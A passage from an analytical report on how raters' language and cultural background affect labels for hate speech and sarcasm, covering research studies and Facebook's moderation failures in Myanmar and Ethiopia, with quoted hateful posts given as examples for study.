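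Dewaele's respondents were volunteers, mostly women, and about a quarter had a doctorate. Moderators at an outsourcing firm may have learned English very differently. In *Cunt*, Dewaele (2018) again reported that second-language users underestimated how offensive the word is, but the data came from the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Dewaele also left out words about race and sexual orientation, which matter most for hate speech. *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms. Emotion-Related Language Choice Revisited* (Gawinkowska, Paradowski and Bilewicz, 2013) included ethnic slurs. In this study, 61 Polish students, all fluent in English, translated a text full of insults, some from Polish into English and some from English into Polish. They rated the insults in the original and in their own translations from 1 to 5. The average rating for slurs against social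 groups rose from 2.43 to 2.79 in the translations into English and fell from 2.87 to 2.12 in the translations into Polish. Ratings of other swear words showed no such change.

Gawinkowska and colleagues think people feel freer to use slurs in a foreign language because the social norms of their own language matter less there. If so, a Polish moderator who translates an English slur for a colleague may choose a milder word without meaning to. The students may also have found English slurs harsher than Polish ones of equal strength. If so, a moderator like them would tend to rate the English slur too severely. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the students who chose the words also rated them.

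Native speakers can disagree about another country's insults as well. Sendek, Herzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Social acquisition context matters*, had 62 North Americans and 63 people in England rate taboo words from 1 to 9. The averages for the words they went on to use in their experiment were:

| Raters | American taboo words | British taboo words |
|---|---|---|
| American | 5.91 | 4.20 |
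| British | 4.87 | 4.40 |

The American raters found British taboo words milder than their own. Recordings of brain activity from 23 American students also showed weaker reactions to the British words. But American and British raters gave the British words almost the same scores, and this is the comparison that matters when recruiting raters for British posts. The two groups differed more over American words, which the British raters found milder than the Americans did.

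Averages can hide differences over particular words. Dewaele summarises an earlier comparison of British and American respondents' ratings of 30 words. The British respondents found four of the words more offensive than the Americans did, including "bollocks", while the Americans found a third of the 30 more offensive, including "jerk". If a project has to grade insults by strength, it can collect scores for common words from native speakers of the relevant variety and give raters the list. Raters will still need to adjust for context, such as teasing between friends.

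### Indian raters and American sarcasm

Sarcastic writers mean something different from what they literally say, usually to mock someone or something. Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013) point out in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation* that many sarcastic tweets put a positive word next to a bad situation. One tweet in their dataset reads "Back to the oral surgeon #yay". Readers have to know that the situation is bad to recognize the sarcasm, and whether they know this may depend on where they live.

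In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) had two Indian linguists relabel 2,278 tweets from Riloff and colleagues' dataset and 5,854 discussion forum posts, all of which American raters had already labelled. Both linguists were women over 50 with more than 8,000 hours of experience annotating English, but they knew American culture mainly from international news.

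| Kappa between | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| The two Indian linguists | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| First linguist and the American labels | 0.524 | 0.569 |
| Second linguist and the American labels | 0.508 | 0.288 |
| The original American raters | 0.81 | Not reported |

The linguists agreed with each other more than with the Americans, which suggests they shared some assumptions the Americans did not. Different instructions could also have produced part of the gap, since Joshi and colleagues don't report giving the linguists the original raters' guidelines.

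Several of the linguists' difficulties came from missing facts:

- **Footballers.** A tweet predicted "free flowing football" from West Ham with Carlton Cole and Carroll up front. The linguists didn't know the players, so they couldn't tell whether the writer was pleased. West Ham is an English club, and some of the American raters may not have known either.
- **Terri Schiavo.** A forum post said she was surely "fully aware" of what President Bush had done for her. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage, and politicians had tried to stop doctors from removing her feeding tube. The linguists had to look her up.
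- **A sunny day.** One tweet said "Suns out and I'm working, #yay". The linguists weren't sure that a sunny day is pleasant, given the heat in India, and labelled the tweet as not sarcastic.
- **Work.** They missed the sarcasm in "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" because they didn't think of a long commute, or of the possibility that the writer had lost the job.

A rater can look up who Schiavo was, but a search won't help one who doesn't realise that Americans might resent working on a sunny day. Some posts would be hard for anyone to judge. The linguists couldn't decide whether "I have the worlds best neighbors!" was sarcastic, and an American who had never met the neighbours would have the same problem.

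On the tweets, the linguists' main problem was seeing too much sarcasm. The first linguist saw it in almost 400 tweets that the Americans had not labelled sarcastic, and missed it in about 77 that they had. Both linguists said that the task made them suspicious of every sentence. Americans asked to look for sarcasm in thousands of tweets might also become suspicious, so some of the extra labels may have little to do with culture.

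The forum posts showed the opposite pattern. The second linguist recognised sarcasm in only 41% of those the Americans had called sarcastic. Joshi and colleagues think both linguists overlooked sarcasm when it took up a small part of a long post.

### Did the wrong labels matter?

Joshi and colleagues then trained classifiers on the American labels and on the Indian ones, and tested them against American labels. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sarcastic text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

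| Training labels | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.816 | 0.734 |
| Indian (average of the two linguists) | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.221 | 0.480 |

The drops in performance were small enough that chance could explain them, even though the linguists and the Americans disagreed about one tweet in five. If the two sets of tweet labels were equally good for training, a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the linguists' difficulties didn't significantly harm the classifiers.

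That doesn't show that they did no harm. Scores fell on both datasets and on every measure reported, and on forum posts the classifier lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing. A larger test might have found a clear difference.

The classifiers were also too simple to show much. They used single words and ignored word order, so they could learn that "#yay" often signals sarcasm but had little chance of interpreting a joke about Schiavo, however accurately people labelled it. A program that calls every forum post "not sarcastic" would be right 87% of the time, but the forum classifiers were right only 84% of the time when trained on American labels and 79% when trained on Indian labels. Modern language models can learn much more from their training data, including a rater's misunderstandings, although they may already have learned who Schiavo was.

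Testing only against American labels also favours the American training data, because a classifier trained on one group's labels learns some of that group's habits, and those habits raise its score when the same group supplies the test labels. Joshi and colleagues don't report a test against Indian labels. For a company that wants to detect sarcasm in American posts, American labels are probably still the better standard, but they aren't the writers' own account of what they meant.

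Joshi and colleagues also tried to predict which texts the linguists and the Americans would label differently, so that a project could send those texts to Americans only. They call the results effective, but the areas under the curve were just 0.56 and 0.59. The predictions for tweets were right 67% of the time, while assuming that the raters would always agree would have been right 80% of the time, so using the predictions to route posts would not have helped.

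### Newer work on varieties of English

Researchers have since tried to build datasets for several kinds of English, but even finding suitable texts is difficult. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), an Indian and a British annotator read 150 reviews and guessed whether each was in Australian, British or Indian English. They could also answer "Cannot say" but seldom did. They agreed on only 62 reviews (kappa 0.191), and half of their disagreements were over Australian and British English. The British annotator called 48% of the reviews British.

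The reference labels were based on the location of the place under review, so a British tourist's review of a café in Sydney would be labelled Australian. The annotators may therefore have made fewer mistakes than their scores suggest. But the experiment still supports testing raters before relying on them to notice when a post comes from another country, as does the example of the Arabic speakers who mistook other dialects for Egyptian.

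*Nek Minit* (2025) asks for explanations of sarcasm as well as labels. An Australian and an Indian each explained 150 sarcastic texts from their own country, and the researchers used these explanations to evaluate AI models. A model can answer "needs_context" to indicate uncertainty. Every text in the set is sarcastic, so researchers can use it to test whether a model misses sarcasm but not whether it finds too much of it, as the linguists tended to do with tweets. Asking human raters for explanations would also expose guesses, as it does in recruitment tests.

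Datasets now also exist for languages with few resources. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) contains 436 items in Yorùbá, a West African language. Its annotators reached an average kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.81 among the original American raters in Joshi and colleagues' study. The texts differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result suggests that raters can agree about sarcasm in languages other than English.

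### Look it up, pass it on or decide

Raters need instructions for posts they don't fully understand, and the right action depends on what is missing:

| What the rater doesn't know | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what a name refers to | Terri Schiavo | Look it up, then decide |
| Whether a string of letters is a slur or part of another word | *Kalar htaing*, "chair" | Check a list of harmless words, then decide |
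| What an unfamiliar slang word means | A word with several senses online | Look it up, and pass the post on if more than one sense fits |
| Whether a group is using a slur about itself | *Frocio* without explanation | Pass it to someone who knows that community |
| Whether a word means a state or its people | *Ta-yote* | Read the whole post, and ask whoever wrote the rule if it remains unclear |
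| How strong an insult is in another variety | "Jerk" | Use native speakers' scores for the word, and adjust for context |
| Something only the writer knows | The world's best neighbours | Choose "can't tell", because another rater won't know either |

A moderator who has ten seconds per post can't research an American court case, so the company has to relax the quota for posts that need research or send them to someone else. Raters should also be able to change earlier labels. Joshi and colleagues' linguists often understood a word only after seeing it a few times, and then had to check their previous choices.

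These rules work only when raters notice that they don't know something, so projects also need checks that don't depend on the rater's doubts. Projects can automatically send posts containing certain words to local raters, and have local raters relabel a random sample of posts that outside raters found easy. If the local raters change many of those labels, outside raters should stop deciding that kind of post on their own.

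## Rating political speech in a conflict: Myanmar and Ethiopia

Many of the posts that Facebook left up in Myanmar needed little interpretation. In April 2018, someone commented under a picture of a boatload of Rohingya refugees, "Pour fuel and set fire so that they can meet Allah faster." The comment was still up in August, one of more than 1,000 attacks on Myanmar's Muslims that Reuters found on the site that month, almost all in Burmese (Stecklow, 2018, *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation*). Some called the Rohingya dogs or maggots, although Facebook's rules banned comparing ethnic groups to animals.

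Anyone who could read Burmese could have applied that rule. In Ethiopia, experts who could read the language of a post still disagreed about whether "cockroaches" meant insects or Tigrayans. Hiring people who speak the language would have solved much of the problem in Myanmar, but it doesn't resolve disagreements like this one.

### Myanmar: who read the posts

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. Reuters pieced together the later numbers from internal messages and former staff:

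| | People reviewing content from Myanmar | Active users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2 Burmese speakers | Not reported |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 Burmese speakers | 7.3 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 people at the outsourced operation | 18 million |

The other reviewers in the early years spoke English. One person who had worked in Manila said that when possible hate speech came up in a language the team didn't know, they said so and left it to Facebook. Accenture, the contractor, had moved the work to Kuala Lumpur by 2016 because it expected to find Burmese recruits more easily there.

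On these figures, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for every 1.8 million users in 2015 and one for every 300,000 in June 2018. Much of the improvement may have come too late, since about 700,000 Rohingya had already fled the country. A Facebook official told Reuters that the company did not have enough Burmese speakers and that it was impossible to say how many it had worldwide.

Former reviewers remembered judging 1,000 or more items a day, which leaves at most 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. They sometimes had only a few seconds per item. Facebook said it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

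### Why more reviewers would not have been enough

The reviewers worked through a queue of posts, most of which users had reported, rather than searching for hate speech themselves. The menus for reporting a post weren't in Burmese until the spring of 2018, so until then a user who read only Burmese had to guess which English option meant "hate speech". A post that nobody reported might never reach a reviewer, no matter how many reviewers there were.

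Software could have found some of the unreported posts, but Facebook's systems handled Burmese text poorly, partly because many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi. This font stores letters under different codes from Unicode, the international standard. The same slur could therefore look identical to a person with the right font installed but be stored as two different strings of characters, and a program that looked for one would miss the other.

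Posts that did reach a Burmese speaker could still stay up. Former reviewers told Reuters that Facebook had trained them to err on the side of keeping content and only sometimes let them make exceptions to the rules. A Facebook official said native speakers could take local nuances such as slurs into account. Facebook also made the opposite mistake when it removed harmless posts containing "kalar".

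Suppose there are 100 calls to violence (the numbers are invented). Users report 40, and Burmese-speaking reviewers read 30 of those and remove 24. If the reviewers judged every post they read correctly, they would remove six more. If there were enough of them to read every report, they would remove at most another ten. The other 60 would stay up because nobody had reported them.

We can't fill in the real numbers because Facebook published no data on hate speech in Myanmar, and Reuters collected examples of posts that had stayed up but didn't measure how often reviewers made mistakes. The examples are strong evidence that the operation failed, but they don't show at which stage each post got through.

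### What the investigations concluded

People who knew Myanmar had warned Facebook early. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked in Myanmar, described the danger to about a dozen Facebook staff at a meeting, while others watched by video. "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly," he told Reuters. Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been too slow, and promised more Burmese speakers and better software. Laursen (2018) reported in *Facebook Admits Being Too Slow In Dealing With Its Myanmar Violence Role* that the company had also hired the consultancy BSR. BSR later examined Facebook's moderation of Palestinian posts.

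The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and that its response had been slow and ineffective, though it had recently improved. BSR found that the company hadn't done enough to stop its platform being used to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. Both investigations assessed the company's conduct as a whole, and neither measured how often reviewers mislabelled posts they understood.

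A 2024 UN investigation, summarised by Human Rights Myanmar, studied 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It concluded that coordinated campaigns had spread false stories and dehumanised the Rohingya before and during the army's crackdown. Reviewers could hardly have seen this coordination from their queue, because a reviewer who opens one of those stories sees a single rumour. To recognise a campaign, somebody has to compare the pages and notice that they are spreading the same claims.

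### Ethiopia: two languages out of about 100

The war in Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region, lasted from 2020 to 2022. Data & Society puts the death toll at about 600,000. Facebook's safety systems supported only two of the roughly 100 languages that Ethiopians speak, according to internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited in allAfrica's *Ethiopia*. Much of the human review took place in Nairobi, where Sama moderated Facebook posts from several African countries until 2023.

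In June 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested how well Facebook screened advertisements in Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government. It submitted 12 containing hate speech, and Facebook accepted all of them. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Meta said the advertisements should not have been approved. A week later the group submitted two more, and Facebook accepted those too.

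The result is hard to attribute to bad luck, even with only 12 advertisements. If Facebook had been catching a quarter of such advertisements, the chance of all 12 getting through would have been about 3%. That calculation assumes the tests were independent, but a system that misses an Amharic slur once will probably miss it every time. The experiment also tested the screening of advertisements, which relies heavily on software, and not how well the people in Nairobi judged ordinary posts.

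The best-known case about ordinary posts concerns Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor whom militiamen murdered in 2021 after several Facebook posts called him a traitor and demanded his death. His son Abrham Meareg and others sued Meta in Kenya for about $2 billion. DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content* notes that the High Court there allowed the case to go ahead in April 2025. The court ruled that it could hear the claim, but did not decide whether Facebook's moderation contributed to the murder. According to Data & Society, the claimants were still pursuing the case in January 2026.

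Moderators have separate cases against Meta in Kenya over their working conditions and the loss of their jobs. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that these could also proceed.

### Seven experts and 340 posts

The research institute DAIR investigated what raters need to know to judge posts about the war. For *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, Nuredin Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited seven people who were much better prepared than most moderators. They were activists, journalists and a former moderator, and together they covered Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English.

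The researchers used keywords to collect 5.5 million posts about the war from X, then called Twitter. The experts labelled a sample of 340 over four months, using a codebook based on X's policies on matters such as hateful conduct, violent speech and the glorification of violence. They had three weeks to learn the codebook. To limit the experts' distress, the researchers gave them 55 posts a week, which were meant to take no more than an hour, or about 65 seconds each. When the experts disagreed, they recorded the reason and discussed the post at a meeting before settling its label.

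Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, gives the three main results:

- The experts first disagreed on 71% of posts.
- The figure fell to 40% after deliberation.
- Of the labels that a majority vote would have produced, 51% differed from those the group chose after discussion.

If a single dissenter was enough to count as a disagreement, the 71% could still reflect substantial agreement among the raters. Suppose each rater independently picks the most common label 80% of the time. Two raters will both pick it 64% of the time, three will all pick it 51% of the time, and seven will all pick it only 21% of the time. A rate of disagreement within a group therefore can't be compared directly with the agreement between two raters in another study.

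The lower figure of 40% could be the share of posts the experts still disagreed about after discussing them, or the share of new posts they disagreed about after learning from earlier meetings. The second seems more likely, because the group chose final labels after discussion and the 40% came after five meetings. In that case the meetings also trained the experts, and some of the benefit would carry over to posts that nobody discussed.

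### One word, three meanings

The experts disagreed in some cases because one knew facts that another didn't. *Woyane* (or *weyane*) is the Tigrinya word for "revolutionary". Eritreans use it to mean the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that fought the federal government, but Tigrayans don't use it for the party. According to the study, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic form during the war to suggest that all Tigrayans belonged to the TPLF. The experts learned about these differences only when they discussed why they had labelled a post differently.

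A rater needs to know which meaning the writer intended, because platforms generally protect ethnic groups more strongly than political parties. For example, the invented post "Ethiopia will never be safe until Woyane is gone" is a harsh political opinion that many rules would allow if "Woyane" means the TPLF, but it calls for a whole people to disappear if the word means Tigrayans.

Matching raters to the language doesn't solve this problem. Tigrayans and Eritreans can both be native Tigrinya speakers, so a company that assigns posts by language may send this one to either. Both will understand the sentence, and neither has an obvious reason to ask for help. The codebook also needs to explain how to treat a party's name when people use it for an ethnic group. The experts complained that the codebook lacked new dehumanising words that had appeared during the war.

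Different kinds of experience helped with different posts. Iyer reports that journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and that advocates who worked with the communities seemed better at recognising slurs. An expert could label a post with the hashtag #FakeAxumMassacre as denial of a violent event only if they knew that survivors had described the killings in the town of Axum and that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated their accounts.

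### When a local rater misses the threat

Another post said, in Amharic, "Clean the cockroaches." Out of context, it could be household advice. Ali and colleagues say a rater could recognise it as genocidal only by knowing that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches.

One expert who had been in Tigray during the war didn't make the connection. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war studying and archiving harmful posts, recognised it quickly. The first had lived through a communications blackout, part of what DAIR calls the longest continuous internet shutdown on record. People there knew the most about what was happening around them, but they couldn't see what others were posting about them.

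This is a problem for a company that recruits by birthplace. Local raters were preferred earlier because members of a community share the knowledge needed to understand a text. Here the relevant community was people who had been reading Ethiopian social media during the war, and someone in Tigray had been cut off from those platforms. More generally, the study found that raters who knew the language and culture still missed harmful posts if they hadn't spent enough time on the platforms.

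The example shows that being from the place doesn't guarantee that a rater will understand the post. It doesn't show that raters in the diaspora are better, because it involves only one person in each position. Someone abroad who hadn't been archiving posts might also have missed the phrase, and people who left long ago may not know newer slang.

A recruitment test that asks candidates to explain posts should therefore include recent posts from the platform. Current raters may also need to catch up after a month's leave or an internet shutdown before they resume rating.

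### Discussion or a majority vote

A majority vote works badly when only a few raters know what a phrase means. Suppose three raters judge "Clean the cockroaches", and those who know the phrase label it correctly while the others label it harmless. The table shows how often the panel is right, depending on how common knowledge of the phrase is. The last column assumes that one informed rater can always convince the others.

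| Raters who know the phrase | Correct by majority vote | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

When only one rater in five knows the phrase, a vote among three raters is right less often than one rater chosen at random, who would be right 20% of the time. Three raters who discuss the phrase are right more than 40% of the time. The advantage of discussion nearly disappears as more raters learn the phrase, so a company gains most from having raters discuss new expressions.

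Ali and colleagues interviewed moderators at an outsourcing company that resolved disagreements by majority vote. They say that the larger ethnic or gender group then always wins, whether or not it is right. Tigray has about 6% of Ethiopia's population, so in a team that reflected the country, moderators from Tigray would almost never be in the majority.

But the last column's assumption that one rater can always persuade the others also applies when that rater is wrong. If one rater in five mistakenly believes that a harmless phrase is a coded threat, 49% of panels will flag it. In some of the study's discussions, one expert did convince the rest, perhaps because the expert knew more, as with the cockroaches, or because the others deferred to someone confident or senior. The finding that 51% of labels differed is consistent with either explanation.

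### Was the final label right?

Ali and colleagues had no correct answers to check either set of labels against. Their study shows that deliberation changes many decisions and reduces disagreement, but not that the new decisions are better, although that seems very likely for posts where the discussion brought out a fact.

Raters' judgements of some posts can be checked against evidence. Investigators documented the killings in Axum, so a rater who believes they were fake is mistaken. Archived posts can show whether people were using "cockroaches" for Tigrayans. But the experts also struggled to agree on whether certain posts were dehumanising, and there is no such evidence for how contemptuous a comparison has to be to count as dehumanising.

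Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment by giving the same 340 posts to two separate panels and letting each discuss them without seeing the other's labels. If both panels moved to the same new label, that would suggest they had found the same facts. If they moved in different directions, the result probably depended on who was on each panel. Asking each expert to write down a label in private after the discussion would also show how many had changed their minds and how many had given in to the group.

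### Raters with a side in the war

The research team doesn't claim to be neutral about the war. Ali refers to "the Tigray genocide" in Data & Society, and DAIR uses the same term. In 2024 the New Lines Institute, a think tank, found a reasonable basis to believe that members of the Ethiopian army, the Amhara Special Forces and the Eritrean forces had committed genocide. Others dispute the term. Martin Plaut writes in *Why I do not use the term genocide* (2026) that the world must not forget the crimes in Tigray, but he reserves the word for an attempt to destroy a whole nation or ethnic group.

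Scholars also disagree about who was spreading falsehoods. Abbink, of the African Studies Centre in Leiden, attributes disinformation during the war first to the TPLF and its sympathisers, and "to a lesser extent" to the government and its supporters. A panel that shared this view might have looked harder for false claims by Tigrayan activists than for slurs against Tigrayans. The seven experts may have agreed more easily if they already held the same view of the war.

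But nobody has shown that the experts' sympathies distorted their labels. *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War*, also from DAIR, accuses both supporters and opponents of the Ethiopian and Eritrean governments of demonising their enemies. People with no connection to the war would have been much less likely to recognise the post about cockroaches.

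The disagreement over "genocide" does affect how denial is labelled. #FakeAxumMassacre denies that an event took place, while Plaut accepts that terrible crimes took place but objects to calling them genocide. If the codebook's only criterion is "denies the genocide", a rater could put both in the same category. A rule that names the event, such as "denies that soldiers killed civilians in Axum", would cover the hashtag but not an argument about definitions.

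Researchers can also separate raters' politics from their reading of the rules by asking about both. *Who Should Set the Standards* (2025) studied Arabic posts that Facebook had removed during the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It asked Arabic-speaking raters whether each post should be removed under Facebook's rules, and whether it should be removed in their own opinion. It found clear disagreement between Facebook's removals and what these raters considered harmful. The raters may have sympathised with the people who wrote the posts, so the disagreement doesn't prove that Facebook was wrong. But with both answers, a researcher can at least see whether a rater thinks the rules allow a post or wishes that they did.

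It would be easier to tell which disagreements were political if Ali and colleagues' experts had answered both questions and the panel had included people who supported the government during the war. But those people might have refused to take part, and some of the other experts might reasonably have refused to sit with them.

### Why moderators keep quiet

The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators who worked on African content for a single outsourcing company, which the study calls OutModeration. Several of the obstacles the moderators described have little to do with what they know.

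The company required moderators to memorize the platform's policy. When it was short of staff, it also gave them content in languages or dialects they didn't speak. Moderators could ask about an ambiguous rule, but the platform's representatives usually had the final say, and complaints about the rules rarely changed anything. "We turn [moderators] into robots," one quality analyst, who checks other people's decisions, told the researchers.

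A moderator can get a low accuracy score for knowing more than the analyst who sets the answer. For example, a moderator might remove the threat "Clean the cockroaches", and an analyst who doesn't know the phrase might mark the removal as a mistake. The study describes penalties for moderators whose scores fall below the standard twice in a row, so after one low score, a sensible moderator will start giving the answer the analyst expects. Agreement will rise and the company will appear to apply its policy more consistently, even though the moderator has stopped flagging a threat they recognize.

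These accounts come from a small group at a single company, and the interviewers weren't detached from the subject. Fasica Gebrekidan, one of the study's authors, is a former moderator who wrote a separate report for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), based on her own experience and interviews with former colleagues. Her report adds useful testimony but doesn't independently confirm the study. X didn't respond to an invitation to comment on the study, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*.

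A company can easily test for this problem. It can let moderators mark an analyst's correction as disputed, leave disputed items out of moderators' scores until someone else has reviewed them, and count how often the moderator was right. Ali and colleagues recommend removing the harshest penalties, holding frequent meetings where moderators can disagree without fear, and having moderators help update the policies.

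### What discussion costs

A platform can't hold a meeting about every post. If seven experts disagree on 71% of a week's 55 posts, they have 39 to discuss. At two minutes each (an invented figure), the meeting takes 78 minutes, which is about nine hours of paid time across the seven experts. Three moderators judging the same 55 posts separately, at 29 seconds each, would take about 80 minutes of paid time in total.

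Expert discussion is more worthwhile when it decides more than one post. Once the experts have explained "Clean the cockroaches", the company can add the phrase to its glossary, with a date and some examples, and search for other posts that use it. An hour spent on that phrase could correct thousands of labels, whereas discussing for an hour whether one rude joke about a general is dehumanising may correct only one.

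A panel's time is best spent on phrases that are suddenly spreading or that moderators from different groups label differently. It should also see some posts that the moderators all labeled the same way, in case they all missed the same code word. The panel has to meet often during a war, because a glossary written before the fighting won't contain the words people invent after it starts.

Moderators need to act on some posts before the panel's next meeting. When a post names a person and calls for his death, as the posts about Meareg Amare did, he could be killed during a delay of a few days. A moderator who suspects a threat of this kind needs the authority to hide the post at once, and the panel can restore it later if the suspicion was wrong.

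### Moderation in 2026

Meta now uses its language models for much of this work on Facebook. In January 2025 it announced that its systems would stop searching for less serious violations and rely on user reports instead. Human Rights Myanmar says Meta's own transparency data show a sharp fall in proactive moderation since then.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar identified 232 Facebook posts that international standards would allow or require authorities to restrict. More than half attacked the Rohingya. The group watched each post for a month, reported those that were still up, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

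More than half of the posts disappeared before Human Rights Myanmar reported them, a better result than Reuters's 2018 findings might have suggested. The two investigations aren't directly comparable, though, because Reuters counted only posts that had stayed up. We also can't credit Facebook with all the deletions, since some users may have deleted their own posts. The organisation found the posts by searching for particular words and following tips, so the share that disappeared may differ for hate speech in general. It also left out the most dangerous posts because it reported those immediately.

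Reporting achieved little, and more than a third of the original posts were still public after the reports and appeals. Facebook's rejections arrived at such regular intervals that Human Rights Myanmar suspects some reports expired unassessed, though it says it can't prove this. If it is right, waiting for users to report posts is an especially weak policy in Myanmar. In 2015, users had to report posts through English menus, and the company had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers. The menus are in Burmese in 2026, but users' reports may go unread.

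Most of the 232 posts spread invented stories about a group, blamed all its members for a crime or dehumanised them, without openly calling for violence. Judging these posts requires the most knowledge of the country. It is hard to see how a system would recognise a fabricated story about a village if the software had no information about what had happened there and no reviewer knew.

Chala (2026) audited how AI systems that detect hate speech affect fact-checking and counterspeech (posts that answer hatred) in two Ethiopian languages, Amharic and Afan Oromo. The audit used more than 800 posts written between 2020 and 2025 by activists, influencers and ordinary users. A post that quotes "Clean the cockroaches" to condemn it contains the same words as the threat, so a classifier that relies on words alone could remove the reply along with the original.

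Two people labelled the posts in the audit and then reconciled their differences. That is a reasonable way to make a standard for testing software, but it has the same limit as the experts' final labels. If neither person recognised a code word, a classifier that also missed it would count as correct. The posts were chosen deliberately, not at random, so we can't use the results to estimate how often classifiers make mistakes across a whole platform. The audit didn't test Tigrinya.

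If moderators in Nairobi labelled threats as harmless because they didn't recognise a phrase, were outvoted or feared a low score, Meta models trained on those decisions may repeat the mistakes across far more posts than moderators could review. Correcting the worst mistakes would mean searching old decisions for phrases that experts have since explained, and having informed raters relabel those posts before the next model is trained on them.

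## Telling misreadings from differences of judgement

Five people in each of five countries read the joke "Why did they plant trees in harlem? For free public transit." Most of the raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States labelled it hate speech, but most of those in South Africa did not. Understanding the joke requires knowing that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York and that racists compare Black people to monkeys. The South Africans may never have heard of Harlem, in which case their label was a misreading, because they would change it after learning what the joke means. Or they may have understood the joke and decided that it fell short of hate speech. That would be a difference of judgement, a disagreement that remains when both sides understand the content.

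Labels alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from a misreading or a difference of judgement. When panels from two countries disagree about a post, the outside raters may have misread it, the local raters may have misread it because they missed a reference, or both may have misread it in different ways. Both panels may also have understood the post but disagree about what counts as hateful. Knowing which panel flags more posts doesn't help, because that panel may be recognising insults that the other misses or mistaking harmless words for insults.

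### Five countries and 1,580 posts

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called CREHate from 1,580 English posts, including the Harlem joke. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American dataset. They collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, by searching for words that local people had supplied. Each country's label for a post was the one most of its five raters chose. On 692 posts, or 44%, at least two of the five countries had different labels. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74%.

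Any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts. Lee and colleagues measured this by pooling the raters from all five countries and repeatedly drawing two panels at random. These mixed panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for an average pair of countries. Nationality therefore seems to add about two disputed posts in every 100 to the 19 that mixed panels dispute, and seven when the two countries are Singapore and South Africa. These increases are probably a little low, since the mixed panels also contain people from different countries. Comparing two panels from the same country would be better, but would take more than five raters per country.

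Two of the researchers then looked at 400 of the 692 posts and chose a likely reason for each disagreement. They chose sarcasm most often, followed by what they call personal bias. Their example of sarcasm is "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?", which a rater could take as friendly teasing or as mockery. Their example of personal bias is a comment accusing an Irish person of supporting terrorists because they supported the Provisional IRA, which had killed two Australian civilians.

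A disagreement for either reason could involve a misreading. A rater may miss the sarcasm in the remark about cards, or notice it and still not find the remark hateful. The researchers didn't know the raters' opinions, so they inferred personal bias from the topic, such as politics or Covid-19. But an Australian who remembers the killings also knows something that a Singaporean may not. A Singaporean post about "the repeal of 377A" shows missing knowledge more clearly. Section 377A criminalised sex between men in Singapore, and a rater who hasn't heard of it can hardly tell what the post is about.

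Lee and colleagues asked raters to think about how people of their own nationality would see each post, which makes the labels harder to interpret. A label may be the rater's guess at what compatriots would think rather than the rater's own opinion.

### The same memes in five languages

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China rate the same 300 memes, with the captions translated into their own languages. At least five people from each country rated each meme. The Chinese panel labelled about 63% of the memes as hate speech, the Indian panel 60% and the American panel 51%.

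The Indian panel labelled slightly more memes as hate speech than the American panel did, and the two panels disagreed on 33% of the memes, the most of any pair of countries. Given the totals, about 63 memes were hate speech only to the Indian panel and about 36 only to the American panel. If the Indian panel were simply stricter, there would be hardly any memes in the second group.

One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German panel labelled that meme hate speech. Hundreds of people reported sexual offences in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, and the reports set off a bitter argument about refugees. Raters elsewhere who didn't know this would have had little reason to object.

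To find out why the American and Indian panels disagreed, Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain the memes the panels had labelled differently. The researchers sorted the explanations into themes and attributed 84.6% of the disagreements to cultural factors, 10.3% to ambiguity and 5.2% to language errors.

The cultural factors include both missing knowledge and differences of judgement. Some memes relied on a stereotype about Asians that exists in the United States but not in India, and explaining it might have changed an Indian rater's mind. For another meme, about a father and his children, the explanation was that Indians would find it insulting to the father, whom they see as entitled to discipline his children, while Americans expect parents to follow society's rules. Both panels could understand that meme and still disagree. The seven people were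 explaining other people's labels, so they may have guessed some of the reasons wrong.

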